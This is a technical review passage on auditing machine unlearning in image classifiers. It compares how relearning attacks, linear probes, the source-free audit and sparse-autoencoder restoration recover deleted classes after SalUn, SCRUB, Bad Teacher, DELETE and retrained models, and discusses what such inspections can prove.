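Before the attack, SalUn and DELETE both had a forget accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10. SalUn's low figure on CIFAR-100 isn't evidence of successful unlearning, because this version of SalUn, which used no retain images, had already reduced retain accuracy to 23%. Fisher forgetting did well on relearn time in the 2019 experiments, but on CIFAR-100 five images per class restored accuracy on the deleted class almost completely.

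The choice of α can change how SalUn compares with retraining. At α = 1, the attack recovered 97.42% of the forget set from the SalUn model and 58.70% from the retrained model. At α = 0.6, it recovered 76.18% and 2.24%, respectively. SalUn looks worse than retraining at both settings, but the gap is 39 points at α = 1 and 74 points at α = 0.6.

Other tests of the same attack gave different figures. Dehghani and colleagues deleted each CIFAR-10 class in turn and ran the attack on held-out images. They recovered an average of 70.86% after Bad Teacher, 44.35% after SalUn, 1.39% after SCRUB and 10.51% from the retrained model. Habbati and colleagues used a five-image test that compares distances to class centres. In their test, SalUn scored about 52 points above the retrained model on CIFAR-10 but close to it on CIFAR-100. SalUn scored well above the retrained model on CIFAR-10 in all three studies.

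Ha and colleagues also built a defence, Spotter, which trains the network to scatter the forget class's features. Adding it to SalUn reduced recovery on CIFAR-10 from 95.34% to 0.34%. The most successful of 500 attacks, each using 100 images, recovered only 2.26%. But scattering a class doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose the features of every car image have a small component along one shared direction and large components along many directions that vary between images. No image would closely match the class average, but a linear probe could still identify all the cars by putting a large weight on the shared direction.

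The main objection to the attack is that it uses real, labelled images. Dehghani and colleagues argue that training on such images may create a new region for the class even when unlearning has left little of the class behind. The retrained model's 58.70% supports this objection. Jeon and colleagues' test with 2% of the training data has the same problem.

### The Source-Free Relearning Audit

Dehghani and colleagues responded with a test that uses no images to relearn the class. Their Source-Free Relearning Audit needs only the unlearned model and the name of the deleted class. It works on random feature vectors, which go straight into the output layer without passing through the encoder. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the steps are:

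1. Draw vectors of 512 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and give each one to the output layer.
2. Collect 500,000 vectors that the output layer assigns to each of the nine remaining classes.
3. For each class, keep the 500 vectors with the highest confidence and leave their labels unchanged.
4. Also keep the 500 vectors with the lowest confidence, but relabel them as the forget class.
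5. Freeze the encoder and train the output layer on these 9,000 vectors.
6. Measure accuracy on real test images of the forget class and the remaining classes.

If the deleted class is "automobile", the training set for step 5 therefore has 4,500 vectors each labelled as one of the other nine classes and 4,500 labelled "automobile". None of the vectors comes from a photograph, and most could not, because ResNet-18's features are never negative and about half the random numbers are negative. Generating and selecting the vectors takes about a second on one GPU.

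Dehghani and colleagues chose low-confidence vectors because these tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where the deleted class may have left a gap. They do not assume that the vectors resemble real automobile features. They relabel the vectors to test whether a new boundary drawn there encloses the real automobiles.

They also worked out when one training step would help. Let μ_S be the average of the relabelled vectors and μ_E the average feature of real forget-class images. For a learning rate η, the relabelled vectors raise the forget class's score relative to a remaining class by approximately

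η μ_S·μ_E,

averaged over real forget-class images. With μ_S = (0.2, 0.1), μ_E = (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.07. A positive product therefore moves the output layer in the right direction, even if the random vectors look nothing like the real features.

This result does not explain the audit's strongest recoveries. For Bad Teacher on CIFAR-10, the product was slightly negative in all ten deletions, yet the audit restored 96% of the class on average. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a positive product is sufficient but not necessary, and that the calculation covers only part of one step. The calculation also omits a correction term that could change the sign. But when they checked one Bad Teacher deletion, the approximation closely matched the exact expression, so the omitted term probably isn't the explanation.

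The model's confidence suggests a simpler explanation. After Bad Teacher, the average confidence was 96% for correctly labelled retain images but only 26% for forget-class images. If the highest logit is near 10 for retain images and near 1 for forget-class images, giving the forget class a constant logit of 3 would assign all of its images, and no others, to that class. Training on low-confidence vectors could similarly teach the output layer to predict "automobile" whenever no other class scores well. Such a model would still separate automobiles from the remaining classes, but it might also label an unfamiliar object an automobile. Testing it on images from outside CIFAR-10 would help show whether the audit had recovered a specific class or only the model's uncertainty.

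### The Relearning Score

Forget accuracy alone is a poor measure of relearning, because a model that answers "automobile" every time recognises every automobile. The Relearning Score therefore combines recovery of the forget class with preservation of the others. With accuracies written as fractions,

R_r = 1 − max(0, retain accuracy before − retain accuracy after)

R_f = max(0, forget accuracy after − forget accuracy before)

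score = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f).

"Before" and "after" mean before and after the audit, and all accuracies are on test images. A score of 0 means the audit recovered nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the class without reducing accuracy on the other classes.

For example, the audit raised DELETE's mean forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 95.19%, while retain accuracy fell from 94.97% to 90.82%. So R_r = 1 − 0.0415 = 0.9585, R_f = 0.9519, and the score is

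2 × 0.9585 × 0.9519 / (0.9585 + 0.9519) ≈ 0.955.

Dehghani and colleagues report 0.97 for DELETE in their main results because they give the highest score among the ten deletions, not the average.

The score penalizes a drop in retain accuracy only lightly. An update that fully restored the forget class but lowered retain accuracy by 20 points would still score 0.89. Dehghani and colleagues therefore report the accuracies alongside the scores, and they suggest setting a limit on the drop, such as five points, and reporting the highest score within it. DELETE's average drop is within that limit on CIFAR-10 (4.15 points) but exceeds it on CIFAR-100 (7.23 points).

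### How much of the class came back

The table gives mean accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Dehghani and colleagues selected ten classes and deleted each in turn.

| Model | CIFAR-10, forget accuracy before | CIFAR-10, forget accuracy after | CIFAR-10, retain accuracy after | CIFAR-100, forget accuracy after | Tiny-ImageNet, forget accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
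| Retrained | 0.00 | 32.72 | 92.42 | 46.70 | 39.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 31.98 | 93.26 | 33.50 | 37.80 |
| SalUn | 8.41 | 80.92 | 89.56 | 35.70 | 22.80 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.18 | 91.05 | 75.00 | 35.80 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.13 | 96.24 | 88.15 | 97.10 | 44.20 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 95.19 | 90.82 | 61.40 | 33.80 |

On CIFAR-10, the audit restored most of the accuracy on the deleted class after SalUn and almost all of it after Bad Teacher and DELETE. After SCRUB, accuracy was within half a point of the retrained model's, consistent with SCRUB's results on linear probes and the Information Difference Index.

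On CIFAR-100, the order of SCRUB and SalUn reversed. The audit raised SCRUB's forget accuracy from 1% to 75%, about 28 points above the retrained model's, while SalUn's ended 11 points below it. SCRUB's retain accuracy before the audit was only 71%, against the retrained model's 80%, so better settings might have changed its result. Jeon and colleagues had also found more information about the deleted class in SCRUB's features on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

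The audit also works on other architectures. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it restored 97.21% of the class after Bad Teacher and 77.29% after SalUn, compared with 12.35% for the retrained model.

### Subtracting the retrained model's score

Like the earlier probes, the audit can partly teach a model a class that it never saw. After the audit, the retrained ResNet-18 models recognised between 33% and 47% of the deleted class on average, depending on the dataset. To allow for this, Dehghani and colleagues subtract the retrained model's score for the same class:

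excess score = score of the unlearned model − score of the retrained model.

They report the largest excess among the ten deletions. The averages for CIFAR-10 below come from their scores for individual classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average excess | CIFAR-10, largest | CIFAR-100, largest | Tiny-ImageNet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| SalUn | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
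| SCRUB | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| DELETE | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The largest values exaggerate the difference from retraining. For SalUn, SCRUB, Bad Teacher and DELETE, the CIFAR-10 maximum came from automobile, the class where the retrained model scored lowest (0.22). The average difference is still large for SalUn, Bad Teacher and DELETE, but practically zero for SCRUB. Random variation also inflates the largest of ten differences, so a second retrained model would probably show a positive excess over the first.

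That variation can be considerable. Dehghani and colleagues report a score of 0.40 for deleting class 7 with SCRUB in one analysis and 0.52 in another. This difference of 0.12 is as large as SCRUB's maximum excess on CIFAR-10. The results for Bad Teacher and DELETE are far outside this range.

A positive excess means that the output layer can learn to separate the class more easily than in a model trained without that class. It does not mean that the audit has recovered any training images, and Dehghani and colleagues do not claim that it does.

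### When the audit fails to recover a class

A low audit score is not good evidence that a class was removed. On Tiny-ImageNet, the audit restored 22.80% of the class after SalUn and 39.40% in the retrained model, which alone would make SalUn look more thorough than retraining. But the prototypical attack, run on the same models with five real images, recovered 57.80% after SalUn and only 4.20% from the retrained model.

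SCRUB is another example. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the audit restored only 7.10% of the class, but a linear probe in the same study recognised about 93% of it. The features still separated the class, but the random vectors did not lead the output layer to the right boundary.

The audit is even less reliable when several classes are deleted at once. It is unclear which deleted class a low-confidence vector should represent, so the procedure takes the classes in numerical order and gives each one the remaining vectors with the highest probability for that class. On CIFAR-100, DELETE scored 0 after deleting five classes and 0.28 after deleting ten. Yet the prototypical attack recovered 39% of the five classes and 45% of the ten, so the score of 0 cannot mean that DELETE had removed them. Dehghani and colleagues describe the multi-class version as more fragile and advise against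 interpreting the change in score between five and ten classes as a change in unlearning quality.

Choosing when to stop relearning is a problem here, as it was for relearn time. Dehghani and colleagues used a held-out validation set to choose the best relearned model, and it is unclear whether that set contained real images. If it did, an auditor who has only the model could not choose the same stopping point. An outside auditor would also lack the retrained model needed to compute the excess score.

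Both the prototypical attack and the audit need white-box access, meaning that the tester can read and replace the output weights. The model's owner has this access, as does anyone who downloads a released model. Removing the forget class's row from the output layer before release gives little protection. When Dehghani and colleagues replaced the missing row with random numbers and repeated the audit for one CIFAR-10 class, it still restored 89.70% of the class after SalUn, 95.10% after DELETE and 98.80% after Bad Teacher.

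## When a model that never saw the class can still recognise it

After the source-free audit, retrained ResNet-18 models recognised about a third of the images in a CIFAR-10 class they had never seen. Features that a network learns for some classes help it recognise others. If it has learned to detect wheels and windscreens from trucks, it can use those features to recognise cars. This transfer is the hardest objection to testing features, because a model retrained without the class may also score high. A high score alone therefore cannot show that unlearning failed.

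### How well a retrained network separates an unseen class

Gao and colleagues also trained their linear probe on the full dataset, including the forget class, when they applied it to retrained models. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test images of the deleted classes.

| Classes deleted | Original, linear probe | Retrained, linear probe | Retrained, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.02 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
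| CIFAR-10, three | 94.00 | 67.33 | 37.07 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.00 | 85.20 | 70.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.90 | 60.94 | 43.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one | 60.80 | 46.40 | 71.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 66.08 | 30.36 | 44.30 |

The retrained models all have a forget accuracy of zero, but a probe, which is a new output layer on their features, recognises the missing classes with 30% to 85% accuracy. Transfer is weaker when related classes are deleted together. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five. Deleting one class leaves four related classes from which the model can learn similar features. Each ten-class deletion removed two whole groups, and probe accuracy was 61%, compared with 85% when one class was deleted.

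The strangest result is the 85.20% on CIFAR-100, ten points higher than the original model scored, even though the original had trained on the class. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and Gao and colleagues tried five classes, so the gap is 51 images out of 500. That gap is probably too large to be explained by chance in which images were chosen, but five classes are a small sample of the dataset's 100.

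The way the probe learns may partly explain why it recognises the forget class. The retrained encoder has already fitted the retain images, so they form tight clusters, while the forget-class images are new to it and scatter more widely. To fit both, the probe gives the forget class a large region, which also captures most of that class's test images. This lowers accuracy on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model's own output layer classified 94.74% of retain images correctly, and the probe 90.49%. With three classes deleted, the drop was almost ten points.

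This result is a problem for anyone who wants to subtract the retrained model's score and count only the excess. On a single CIFAR-100 class, the original model scores 75.00 and the retrained model 85.20, so the original's excess is −10.20 points. A rule that passed every model without a positive excess would pass the original, which has forgotten nothing, as well as all seven unlearning methods in the study.

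The Tiny-ImageNet result for one class is even less certain. With 50 test images per class, each image changes the score by two points, and the retrained model's score had a standard deviation of 17 points across the five deleted classes. The two tests also give different results for SalUn, which is nine points above the retrained model by the probe and two points below it by the nearest-centre rule. The nearest-centre rule is itself a linear classifier, and it recognised 71.20% of the class while the trained probe recognised 46.40%, so the probe had not found the best boundary.

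How well a probe recognises the class also depends on how many images of it the probe is trained on. Gao and colleagues used all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of the class, while Jeon and colleagues used about 100 and recovered at most 41% from a retrained ResNet-18. The studies differed in other ways too, but more labelled examples should help a probe learn a class from features that were never trained on it. A retrained model's score is therefore a baseline only for a probe trained in exactly the same way.

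### Restoring a class in a pretrained network

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then deleted "bird" from the first and "gas pump" from the second. They produced their "retrained" model by returning to the pretrained checkpoint and fine-tuning it on the retain set alone.

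Their test uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, measure how often its activity coincides with the forget class, and keep the best 20 for CIFAR-10 or 40 for ImageNette.
2. Match these features between the original and the unlearned model.
3. Run a forget-class image through both models and push the unlearned model's values for those features toward the original's.
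4. Pass the altered activity through the unlearned model's remaining layers and record the label.

The features do seem specific to the class. When Jang and colleagues switched off the 20 bird features in the original model, accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than a quarter of a point.

If a feature's value is h_o in the original model and h_u in the unlearned one, the new value is

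h_u + α (h_o − h_u).

With α = 1, this copies the original value. Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If the original value is 1.0 and the unlearned value is 0.2, the new value is 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2, about eight times the original.

The table gives forget-class accuracy in per cent, before restoration and after restoring at one of three layers.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | ImageNette, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
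|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 95.70 | 99.60 | 99.40 | 0.00 | 43.44 | 84.83 | 98.97 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 63.30 | 72.80 | 96.30 | 0.00 | 33.17 | 97.14 | 100.00 |
| SCRUB | 6.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 95.87 |
| Bad Teacher | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 2.86 | 7.40 | 1.19 |

EU-k, which retrains the last k layers from random weights, stayed at zero on both datasets, whichever layer the researchers restored. Jang and colleagues conclude that a retrained model can still recognise the class because its features come from pretraining, and they recommend resetting layers, as EU-k does.

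The conclusion about pretraining is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The test takes the bird signal from the original model's response to the same photograph, amplifies it and injects it into the retrained model. A high score shows that the retrained model's later layers turn that signal into the label "bird", not that its own earlier layers detected a bird. This is odd because the retraining data had no examples with that label. One explanation is that such large values lower the other nine scores until "bird" is left with the highest. Injecting equally large random values would test this.

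Low scores are also unreliable evidence of deletion. If an unlearning method leaves a layer unchanged, h_o equals h_u, and the formula changes nothing. A head-distilled model has the original encoder and a new output layer, so it would score zero at every layer and count as a complete deletion. EU-k also freezes its earlier layers, so its zeros may have the same cause wherever the tested layer was frozen. Bad Teacher scores close to zero as well, but in Dehghani and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on a vision transformer unlearned with this method recognised about 97% of the class.

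Ordinary probes provide stronger evidence for the role of pretraining. Gao and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with one class left out. A probe still recognised 97.71% of that class, compared with 98.17% for the original model. After twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes were deleted, the probe recognised 81.44% with the pretrained transformer and 30.36% with the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The two models also differ in architecture, but the gap is so large that pretraining is the obvious reason for most of it.

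The pretraining data for these networks almost certainly included pictures of birds. If the request covers a customer's fine-tuning photographs, retraining from the pretrained checkpoint satisfies it, because the pretraining images were never part of the forget set. But an owner who has promised a model that never learned from pictures of birds can't start from that checkpoint, and the right reference would be a network pretrained without them.

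### What the retrained model is a standard for

Researchers disagree about how to use the retrained model's score. Some want an unlearned model to match it, some object only when the unlearned model scores higher, and others want unlearning to remove more than retraining does. Much of this disagreement disappears once the purpose of the deletion is clear.

Matching suits an owner who must end up with the model that would have existed without the data. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, argue that the match has to include the features, because people go on training models after unlearning. Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model give identical outputs, and someone updates only the output layer with one training step on an image x_i. The scores for another image x then change by

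−η (h(x)·h(x_i)) g_i,

where η is the learning rate and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for x_i. Identical outputs make g_i the same in both models, but the product of the features can differ. Let x_i be a truck and x a car, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of −0.5 for the truck score. If the product is 0.8 in one model and 0.1 in the other, the car's truck score rises by 0.04 in the first and by 0.005 in the second. The models agreed before the step and disagree after it.

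Matching can even require an unlearned model to gain features. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a dataset in which a shortcut predicts the label everywhere, while a second clue is right in the retain set and reversed in the forget set. They scaled the clue so that the two groups cancel out, however small the forget set is. Training on everything learns only the shortcut. Retraining without the forget set learns the second clue, which eventually dominates. Random labelling does not make this switch. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5 times as strong as the new feature, whereas under retraining that ratio falls to zero. (The forget set here contains both labels, so it is not a class, and the dataset is built to produce the effect.)

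Their experiments on real images did delete classes, one from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups. They froze each model's encoder and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained model reached 90.29% accuracy and the original 89.71%, but SalUn reached only 80.40% and random labelling 75.46%. SalUn had lost features that retraining would have kept, and a test only for leftover information would miss this failure. When they put the missing features back into the SalUn model, it regained most of the lost accuracy. Adding random features did not have the same effect.

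*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), a study of language models, also counts it as a fault when unlearning removes more than retraining without the material would. At the same level of forgetting, methods that steer a model back toward its state before it learned the material ended up about twice as close to the retrained model as methods that only raise the loss on that material. The loss-raising methods raised the loss far above the retrained model's.

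Counting only the excess over a retrained model's score is more lenient, but it fits a complaint about particular data. A person whose photographs an owner has deleted can object to what the model learned from them, but hardly to what it would have learned from everyone else's. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* for networks that several organisations train together, each holding part of every input. Their probe classifies inputs as forget class or not, so guessing is right about half the time. Retrained models scored between 54% and 83% on six datasets, including 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% on CIFAR-100, so the researchers treat the raw score as uninformative and report the gap between the unlearned and retrained models. On chest X-rays, boundary unlearning had a forget accuracy of zero but a probe score of 94.7%, 15.4 points above retraining.

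As with the Information Difference Index, a low excess can come from damage to the model as well as from unlearning. In the same study, UNSIR scored 13.3 points below the retrained model on CIFAR-10, but its retain accuracy was 23.3% against 89.7%. Yu and colleagues also ran boundary unlearning for longer on CIFAR-10, and after 20 epochs the gap had shrunk to 0.6 points while retain accuracy had fallen to 21.8%.

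Neither approach suits an owner who wants to remove an ability, so that nobody can build a recogniser for some class from a released encoder. An encoder retrained without the class would serve just as well for building one, so the owner has to remove more than retraining does. Transfer limits how much can be removed. A face-recognition encoder, for example, is useful largely because it can tell apart people who were not in its training data. Making it unable to distinguish one person from everyone else, while it still distinguishes all the others, is a different task from deleting that person's photographs, and may be much harder.

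A retrained model is an imperfect reference even for deleting data. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, a study of models that answer questions about pictures, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) use a retrained model but deny that it is a gold standard. The retain data may contain information related to the forget set, the result depends on one training recipe, and other models trained on the retain data would be equally valid. Whether unlearning brings a model closer to the retrained one also depends on what is compared. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept a retain accuracy of at least 0.70, 132 moved closer to the retrained model's accuracies, but 159 moved further from it in their internal activity.

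### Methods that remove more than retraining

Gao and colleagues favour removing more than retraining does, even if output accuracy falls somewhat, because the retrained model still has transferable features. They propose one method for doing this.

The earlier analysis showed that unlearning can reach zero forget accuracy by turning the forget class's output weights away from its features. Class-mean-features unlearning prevents this. At the start of each epoch, it averages each class's features, including the forget class's, subtracts the overall mean and scales each result to length one. It uses these vectors as the output weights and freezes them, then trains only the encoder with the objective of an existing method, such as SalUn's. Because the forget class's weights always point towards its own mean, training can stop the model from recognising the class only by changing the features.

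The CIFAR-10 results for one deleted class are below, in per cent. The retrained model's probe accuracy is 77.35% and its retain accuracy 94.74%.

| Method | Standard, forget accuracy | Standard, probe | Class means, forget accuracy | Class means, probe | Class means, retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.70 | 85.71 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 78.07 | 84.68 | 94.33 |
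| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 54.50 | 68.02 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 33.78 | 60.68 | 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 12.91 | 31.16 | 91.79 |

UNSIR with class means has a forget accuracy of 12.91%, which is worse than standard SalUn's zero. But a probe recovers only 31.16% of the class from its features, compared with 92.57% from SalUn's. Forget accuracy can therefore favour a model that holds nearly all of the class over one that holds less. Damage to the model does not explain the low probe score, since retain accuracy is almost the same as with standard UNSIR.

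The 12.91% forget accuracy could also easily be brought to zero by removing the forget class's row of output weights. That row is an average of the class's features, which an owner who promised deletion should not keep anyway. Removing it would leave the encoder, and so the probe accuracy, unchanged. Used alone, this kind of mask hides a class that is still in the model, but here the encoder training had already removed most of the class.

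Gao and colleagues' results contradict their claim that their methods consistently hold less feature-level information about the class than the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the probe accuracies of random labelling (85.71%) and SalUn (84.68%) with class means are both above the retrained model's 77.35%, and using class means made no real difference for NegGrad+. Across five methods and six settings, 11 of the 30 probe accuracies are higher than the retrained model's, nine of them in settings with several deleted classes. UNSIR is the only method below the retrained model in all six settings, and the only one below it for twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes. The claim holds for every method on a single CIFAR-100 class, but there even the original model has a lower probe accuracy than the retrained one.

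Low probe scores also require caution. When Gao and colleagues applied SalUn with class means to a pretrained transformer and deleted one CIFAR-100 class, the probe recognised 23.20% of its images, while the model's own output layer recognised 53.20%. Both are linear classifiers on the same features, so the probe missed a boundary already in the model. The UNSIR result on CIFAR-10 shows no sign of this problem, because the probe gave the highest of the three scores.

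A model at 31.16% is far from matching a retrained one at 77.35%, just as a negative Information Difference Index is far from zero. The model at 31.16% is the better choice for an owner who wants the class to be unreadable, but not for one who wants to hide the deletion, since an auditor with a probe could immediately distinguish it from a retrained model.

### What inspecting a finished model can prove

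All these comparisons treat unlearning as a property of the finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that it cannot be a property of the model, because training with and without some data can produce the same weights.

The argument starts from a training log, which records the weights after every step and the batch of examples used in it. An auditor can repeat each step and check that the result agrees within a small tolerance. Suppose the model's owner has to delete one image. The owner can forge the log by finding, for every step that used the image, another batch without it that produces nearly the same update, and recording that batch instead. The forged log passes the audit and does not contain the deleted image, even though the weights have not changed. If unlearning is defined only by the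 weights, the model has both learned and unlearned the image.

Forging works because a training step averages over its batch. If the batches are large and come from the same distribution, their averages are similar, so a substitute is easy to find. Thudi and colleagues tested this with a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They replaced batches that contained one chosen image. With batches of 1,000, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. When the substitutes came from only 1,000 images, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

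The proof does not apply to removing a whole class, because it assumes that the full data and the reduced data come from the same distribution, and removing every airplane changes the distribution. This affects, for example, how training updates the bias of the airplane score. With the usual classification loss, an airplane contributes p − 1 to the gradient for this bias and any other image contributes p, where p is the probability the model gives to "airplane". Early in training, when p is about 0.1 for every image, a batch with one airplane in ten has an average gradient of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and does not change the bias. A batch without airplanes has an average gradient of 0.1. Thudi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so the two steps would differ by 0.001 in this parameter alone, at least ten times the errors they achieved.

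Searching for a better batch would not help the owner much, because every correctly labelled retain image pushes the airplane bias down, and only airplanes push it up. Steps become easier to forge late in training, when the model fits all its images and both gradients are close to zero. But every step in the log has to pass the audit, so a sufficiently careful auditor should catch an owner who presents the original training run as one without airplanes.

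The broader conclusion still holds, for other reasons. A clean log covers only the training it records. The log of Jang and colleagues' retrained transformer would contain no birds from CIFAR-10, but the checkpoint the model started from had probably learned about birds already. An auditor who receives only the finished weights also cannot tell whether a low probe score comes from retraining, from a method that removed more than retraining would, or from a probe that failed to find the right boundary.

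*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) observes that definitions of unlearning that depend on a retrained model generally can't be audited. To give auditors something they can check, it replaces that unknown model with a statistical test of independence. However, its criterion is defined on the model's outputs, which don't show what information the encoder holds about a deleted class.

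Inspecting a model is better at exposing a failed deletion than at confirming a successful one. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scores 15 points above the retrained models, more than three times their standard deviation of 4.55 points, so it very probably retains some trace of the class. But no score, however low, proves that the training data never included the class. To establish that, Thudi and colleagues look to verifiable computation, which would let an auditor confirm which algorithm the owner ran and on which data, together with controls on where the data came from. For a pretrained model, the evidence would also have to cover the starting weights.
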